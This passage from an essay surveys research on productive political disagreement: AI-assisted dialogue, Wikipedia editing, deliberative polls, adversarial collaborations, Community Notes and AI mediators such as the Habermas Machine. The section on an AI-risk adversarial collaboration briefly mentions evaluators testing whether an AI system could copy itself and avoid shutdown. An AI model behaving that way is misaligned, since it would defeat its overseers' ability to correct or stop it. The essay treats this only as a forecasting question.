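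Al-Gharbi's other main suggestion is to argue from the other person's values. A progressive who wants a conservative to support criminal justice reform could look up conservatives who already do and learn how they argue for it. The progressive can learn something from this, but can also use it to win an argument without reconsidering anything. Al-Gharbi partly guards against this by telling people never to say things they don't believe and to be ready to change their minds.

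Al-Gharbi's practical advice draws on other people's research, some of which has not held up well. For example, al-Gharbi says that intelligent and educated people are less likely to change their minds when evidence challenges them, but later experiments on numeracy only weakly support this.

Listening to opponents may also bother allies less than people fear. In six studies with 2,421 people, *Seek and Ye Shall Be Fine* examined attitudes to political allies who try to hear from opponents and understand them better. People generally liked these allies and thought them tolerant and rational, but liked them less the more they seemed to validate the other side's views or seemed likely to adopt them. So Ruth can probably ask Dan questions without upsetting other Democrats, but they may like her less if she tells them that he was right.

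### Help from software

Few people remember these techniques in the middle of an argument, but software can suggest them. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues had pairs of Americans who disagreed about gun control talk online. In some pairs, a language model offered one person alternative wordings for a message before they sent it. The suggestions restated the other person's view, validated their right to hold it or made the message more polite. The writer could ignore the suggestions.

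When software rewrote one person's messages in a conversation about guns, the other person rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to respect opponents' right to their views. Opinions about guns did not change. This is partly reassuring, because a tool that rewrites people's messages could manipulate them. But the software did not help anyone find out whether they were wrong about guns.

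In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) made the chatbot an opponent instead. They asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took the other position, while a small comparison group wrote an essay alone. The chatbot either argued to win or looked for common ground.

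Playing devil's advocate worked less well here than arguing for one's own view, although classroom studies had suggested that it opens people's minds. Among people who argued for their own view, the gap between their feelings about those who agreed with them and those who disagreed ended up 0.21 standard deviations smaller than among the devil's advocates. They also moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the opposing position. This is probably because they had to deal with the chatbot's case for the other side, while the devil's advocates listened to it defend what they already believed. About 17% of the devil's advocates didn't argue the side they were given, which would also have weakened the effect of playing that role.

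The chatbot's manner mattered only for the devil's advocates, who became less polarized when the chatbot looked for common ground. Two weeks later, they also scored slightly higher on a measure of how readily they take other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future research, because they had not planned the analysis and had only ten people from the essay group for comparison. People who had argued for their own view no longer showed the improvement in feelings after two weeks, although the second survey asked about a different issue.

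The changes in opinion are also hard to count as learning. When people argued for their own view, the chatbot always took the opposite side, so it pushed supporters of postal voting towards opposition and opponents towards support. If one group had the better case, the conversations moved that group away from it.

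## Which rules and institutions make disagreement productive?

Ruth and Dan can discuss the voter ID law politely and still ignore awkward facts. If she says that officials turned away 140 voters and he doubts it, neither has to look it up. If they had to write a single encyclopedia article about the law together, they would need wording that both could accept. They would also need a standard of evidence, such as a rule that every figure must have a published source, and someone who could stop Dan if he kept deleting a figure that meets that standard.

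### Writing the same article

Wikipedia's editors work under roughly these conditions. Shi and colleagues studied whether politically mixed teams write better articles, using about 233,000 English-language articles on politics, social issues and science, with every edit up to December 2016.

Most editors don't state their politics, so the researchers inferred them from the articles each editor worked on. Editors who contributed mainly to articles about American conservatism scored close to +1, those who contributed mainly to articles about American liberalism scored close to −1, and those who contributed equally to both, or little to either, scored close to 0. A team's polarization was the variance of its members' scores. This measure is crude, because a liberal who mainly corrects articles about conservatism counts as a conservative. Among 28 Americans who answered a survey, the scores correlated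 at only 0.35 with the party they supported.

To measure quality, Shi and colleagues used an algorithm that sorts articles into Wikipedia's six grades, from "stub" to "featured article". It assigns the same grade as human editors 63% of the time and is within one grade 91% of the time. It detects the features of a well-made article but does not check whether the article is true.

More polarized teams wrote better articles in all three subjects. One unit of variance is the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and a team split evenly between the two extremes. An increase that large multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and by about 2 for social issues and science. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. By the same estimates, an increase of that size would raise the odds by about 12% for political articles,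 3% for social issues and 2% for science. Teams that leaned to either side overall wrote worse articles.

Each Wikipedia article has a "talk page" where its editors argue about changes. On these pages, the most polarized third of teams discussed a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least polarized third, but their vocabulary was 23% more varied. Polarized teams also argued more, made fewer abusive comments and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those that require a neutral point of view and forbid original research. One editor recalled a dispute over the word "refugee" that ended with "legal arguments that would convince an impartial observer". Disputes were more bitter when a lone editor took on a like-minded group, and these often ended with an administrator banning someone.

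We cannot tell from the study how much the policies contributed, because they applied to every article. But on the Croatian edition of Wikipedia, one camp controlled their enforcement. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators gave that edition a far-right slant and blocked editors who objected. The Serbian edition, which is similar in size and faced similar pressures, largely avoided this. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the two, treats the political divisions among Serbian editors as a strength.

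Self-selection could also explain the better articles. People who choose to edit alongside opponents may be unusually patient and might write good articles with anyone. Shi and colleagues reply that Wikipedia has only one article on each subject and no rival of comparable reach, so anyone who wants to influence what the public reads about climate change has to work with opponents. This reduces self-selection, but people who hate arguing can still leave. Good articles might also attract editors from both sides, rather than be good because both sides edited them. The researchers adjusted for an article's length, its number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience, but only an experiment that randomly assigned editors to teams could rule out these explanations.

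### A weekend of deliberation

Deliberative polls reduce self-selection by inviting a random sample of the public. The organisers first survey the sample, then bring people together, usually for a weekend. Participants read arguments for and against each proposal, which a committee of people with different views has checked for balance. They discuss the proposals in small groups, led by moderators who do not share their opinions with the group. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the original survey again in private. They never have to vote or reach a joint decision.

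*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, which brought 523 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. They met in groups of about 13 and considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 voters did not attend but answered the same survey questions.

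Twenty-six of the proposals sharply divided Democrats and Republicans at the start. By the end, the parties' average positions were closer on 22 of them. Compared with the control group, the change was statistically significant for 20 of the 26, including one where both parties ended up in favour. On some proposals Republicans moved most, and on others Democrats did:

| Proposal | Party that moved most | Its support before | Its support after |
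|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | Republicans | 36% | 61% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Each party also rated the other 13 or 14 degrees warmer on a feeling thermometer, while ratings in the control group hardly changed. People who started with the most extreme opinions warmed the most.

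Sunstein's law of group polarization could still hold for ordinary political discussion despite these results. The law is about like-minded groups, and deliberative polls are designed to remove the pressures behind it. Participants heard both sides, because their groups were mixed and their briefing was balanced, and they gave their final opinions in private, where they had no allies to impress. Deliberation also does not always bring parties together. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not sharply divided them.

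Participants can also move closer together without learning. There is no correct answer to how high the minimum wage should be, and they could have agreed on a bad policy. But some of the changes look like responses to good reasons. Democrats worried about the cost of some proposals, given the national debt, and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different economies. Fishkin and colleagues note that in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, so the discussion seems to matter.

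Most of the changes faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each participant's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back at 4.01 ten months later. Across all the issues, the lasting change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's, and hostility between the parties had largely returned. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that deliberation will make society less polarized. Fishkin and colleagues say deliberation can still show what the public would think after considering an issue properly, and that a government could act on the results straight away.

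A year later, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", because participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about who controlled Congress. But the two groups already differed before the weekend. Participants were better educated and 0.33 points more liberal on the ten-point scale, a larger gap than their average shift over the weekend (0.27). Even after the researchers adjusted for such differences, participants with moderately liberal views were more likely to choose Biden than expected. So the weekend may have affected some votes, but its effect was smaller than the 24-point difference between the groups.

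Gastil notes in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation* (2018) that only a handful of attempts to introduce deliberation into politics have had a lasting impact. Flying hundreds of people to a hotel to deliberate is expensive, and politicians are usually free to ignore the participants' conclusions.

### Agreeing on a test in advance

Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, opposing researchers in an adversarial collaboration have to say beforehand what would change their minds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method because he was tired of debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists four steps: the opponents identify exactly what they disagree about, agree on what evidence would settle it, collect that evidence together, and publish the results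 jointly, whoever turns out to be right.

Agreeing on the test beforehand makes the result harder to dismiss. If Ruth runs a study alone and the result goes against Dan, he can say that she measured the wrong thing. He cannot easily say this if he helped to choose the measure. The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, who have campaigned for wider use of the method, also recommend it for politically sensitive research.

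In *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, Diehl, Revers and colleagues (2025) tested rival explanations for why some German students want to cancel controversial talks. Two of the researchers expected students to discriminate against conservative views. Two others expected students to care mainly about academic standards and harm to vulnerable groups. A fifth acted as a neutral referee. They recorded their predictions, then asked 1,003 students about invented talks, such as one arguing that biology determines gender and another arguing that a person's identity does.

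Students were 31 percentage points more likely to want to cancel a talk if its message was conservative, but only 7 points more likely if the speaker was a journalist giving an opinion rather than a professor presenting research. This favoured the first pair, but students might have rejected conservative talks because they expected them to do more harm, rather than because they were conservative.

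The whole team designed two more experiments to test this objection, which in an ordinary dispute the second pair might have published as a critical comment. In the first, telling students about a talk's possible harm raised support for cancelling it by only 4 points, while a conservative message raised it by 20. In the second, students rated the harm themselves. Depending on the type of restriction, between 49% and 66% of the effect of a conservative message seemed to come from the harm students expected, and the rest from the viewpoint itself. Diehl and colleagues conclude that both sides were partly right. Each side had to accept a result it had not predicted, though the exact split between harm and viewpoint is uncertain because disliking a view may also lead people to think it harmful.

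People who take part in adversarial collaborations seldom admit defeat. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 researchers from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About a third said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, a quarter said that nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. One participant said that people just open their minds "a little wider". Nobody said that the results had favoured their opponent more than themselves.

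Most of the researchers still thought their project was better than their other work, and 27 said they would do it again. Serious conflict was rare, partly because neutral arbiters calmed people down, sometimes by negotiating with each side separately. But almost everyone who replied had finished a collaboration, and those who gave up in anger probably think less of the method.

Opponents can also agree on a test that does little to resolve their dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that researchers who need an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction may choose one whose result matters little to any of the theories. Researchers whose prediction fails can then give up that minor prediction and keep their theory.

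### Eighty hours of argument about AI

Disputes about the distant future are the hardest to test. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together people who disagreed about whether artificial intelligence would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eleven "concerned" participants, all specialists, and eleven "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

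The medians in each group were:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance that AI will surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance that AI will do humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

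The groups' forecasts hardly changed, and many of the people who did change theirs gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an earlier and larger tournament. After four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, neither specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views.

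Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain this. They largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive, but disagreed about how soon it would outstrip humans, whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Different starting assumptions lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group thought more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones to extinction.

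The participants also looked for double cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the participants' own forecasts implied that the answer to a top question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair (1.2 of 22.7 percentage points). In the invented example of Ruth and Dan, a neighbouring county's records halved the gap because their dispute depended on one fact they could look up.

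These forecasts are from early 2023, and AI has advanced so much since then that they are a poor guide to what either group would say now, so the exercise is better evidence about discussion than about AI. Even that evidence is limited, because there were only 22 participants and the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly. Still, the participants learned where they disagreed, which is something most political opponents don't know.

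### Rewarding agreement across camps

Few people will spend 80 hours talking to an opponent. Some online systems instead promote statements that people in different camps already support, while feeds ranked by engagement can promote those that make one camp furious with the other.

The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes correcting or explaining posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. At first a simple majority decided which notes the public saw. In March 2022 the platform, then called Twitter, switched to an algorithm that requires support from people who usually disagree. It works out who usually disagrees from their past ratings and does not ask about their politics. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the formula that it fits to the ratings:

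predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale between the camps. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal to people regardless of their camp, and it determines whether the note appears.

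Suppose 80 raters are on the left, with f_u = −1, and 20 are on the right, with f_u = +1. To keep the example simple, μ and i_u are zero. The raters judge two notes:

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | −0.4 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0 | 0.65 |

Note A would win a majority vote, but the algorithm attributes much of its support to the raters' politics and ranks note B higher. This method also makes it harder for a large camp to win by recruiting more raters. If there were 800 left-leaning raters instead of 80, note A's share of the vote would rise, but its appeal across camps would still be 0.50.

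*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examined how contributors rated notes around the time of the switch and concluded that the change reduced polarization. A banner had told contributors about the new rule, so some may have changed their behaviour because they knew that one camp's support was no longer enough. Less divided ratings also do not show that anyone's political opinions changed.

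Agreement is also an imperfect guide to truth. If 90% of the left and 20% of the right found an accurate note about voter fraud helpful, it would score 0.55, less than a bland note that pleases both sides moderately. The system may therefore fail on the questions where correction matters most. But when camps with opposite biases agree, they are less likely to be making the same mistake. According to *Community Notes* (2025), early research suggests that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Collecting ratings takes time, so many people may see a false post before its note appears. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that a small group of very active contributors affects how stable the system's decisions are.

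Whole feeds could work in a similar way. One feed described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) replaced ordinary political posts with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable, but the researchers did not systematically check these predictions.

Polis, an online tool for public consultation, applies the idea to opinions instead of corrections. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to each other, which keeps them from trading insults. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that every group supports. One of its measures, in simplified form, multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 10% of the other scores 0.09, while one supported by 65% of each scores 0.42. Taiwan used Polis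 in 2015 to find rules for Uber that both the company's supporters and taxi drivers could accept. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, Polis shows the structure of a disagreement and does not try to turn it into a single statement.

### A machine that drafts the common ground

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024, is meant to produce a single statement for a small group. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public discussion. Each member writes an opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts statements, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. Members then criticise the leading draft, and the machine revises it.

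According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56% of participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. The lead is modest, but it did not come simply from siding with the majority, because the AI's statements also included dissenting views. Software can also serve thousands of groups at once, while good human mediators are scarce.

Later authors have questioned whether agreement is the right goal. Volpe (2025), as summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that a machine built to maximise consensus may undermine the free exchange it is meant to support, and that Habermas never said discussion should aim at consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) answers part of this critique. It defines common ground as what people accept for the sake of a conversation, without necessarily believing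 it, and says that the machine could instead report where a group agrees and where it disagrees. Ruth and Dan would probably learn more from that report than from a paragraph vague enough for both to agree to.

Participants in such systems still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, which would save time and might produce a sensible compromise. But if Ruth's representative talks to Dan's, Ruth and Dan don't hear each other's reasons.

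### Whom do civility and balance favour?

Rules about how to argue can favour people who already argue that way. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders objected that deliberation rewards calm, general, well-organised arguments, which educated and privileged people have had more practice making. Others may have equally good reasons but express them angrily or through personal stories, and listeners then dismiss them as unreasonable. A tenant facing eviction, for example, will find it harder than her landlord to stay calm about housing policy.

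Organisers could respond by changing the rules without abandoning them. They can forbid insults but allow anger, and treat a personal story as relevant evidence, as Sanders recommended. Decision rules also affect who speaks. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found that women spoke less than their share when men outnumbered them and the group decided by majority vote. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to decide unanimously. Removing all rules would not obviously help quiet people, since it gives more room to those who use hostility to gain status.

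America in One Room offers some evidence on both sides. Its apparent effect on voting was concentrated among people without a college degree and, to some extent, women, so the weekend reached beyond confident graduates. But people with little education were less common among participants than in the control group. When participants discussed whether to deport undocumented immigrants, many talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances, and opinion moved in the immigrants' favour. But the immigrants could not speak for themselves, because the sample consisted of registered voters.

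The objection to balance is that it can make a baseless claim look respectable. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined how leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. About half the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to it and the view that natural causes alone could explain it, although scientists overwhelmingly held the first. A reader who took the coverage as a fair sample of expert opinion would have thought the experts were evenly divided.

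However, a debate can treat people equally without treating their claims as equally well supported. A moderator can give Ruth and Dan equal time and still tell them that audits have found very little fraud. In America in One Room, the briefing gave the strongest evidence-based arguments on each side, and groups could send questions to neutral fact-checkers. Wikipedia's neutrality policy goes further and requires editors to give views space in proportion to their support in reliable sources, so an article about the shape of the Earth doesn't have to give equal space to the view that it is flat.

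Deferring to reliable sources shifts the argument to which sources are reliable, and opponents disagree about that too. A Republican who thinks universities and newspapers lean left will not accept a rule that simply defers to them. Excluding a claim is easiest to defend when its supporters have had a fair chance to produce evidence and failed, as in a test they helped design. Without such a test, it is safer to include the claim and state how weak the evidence is.
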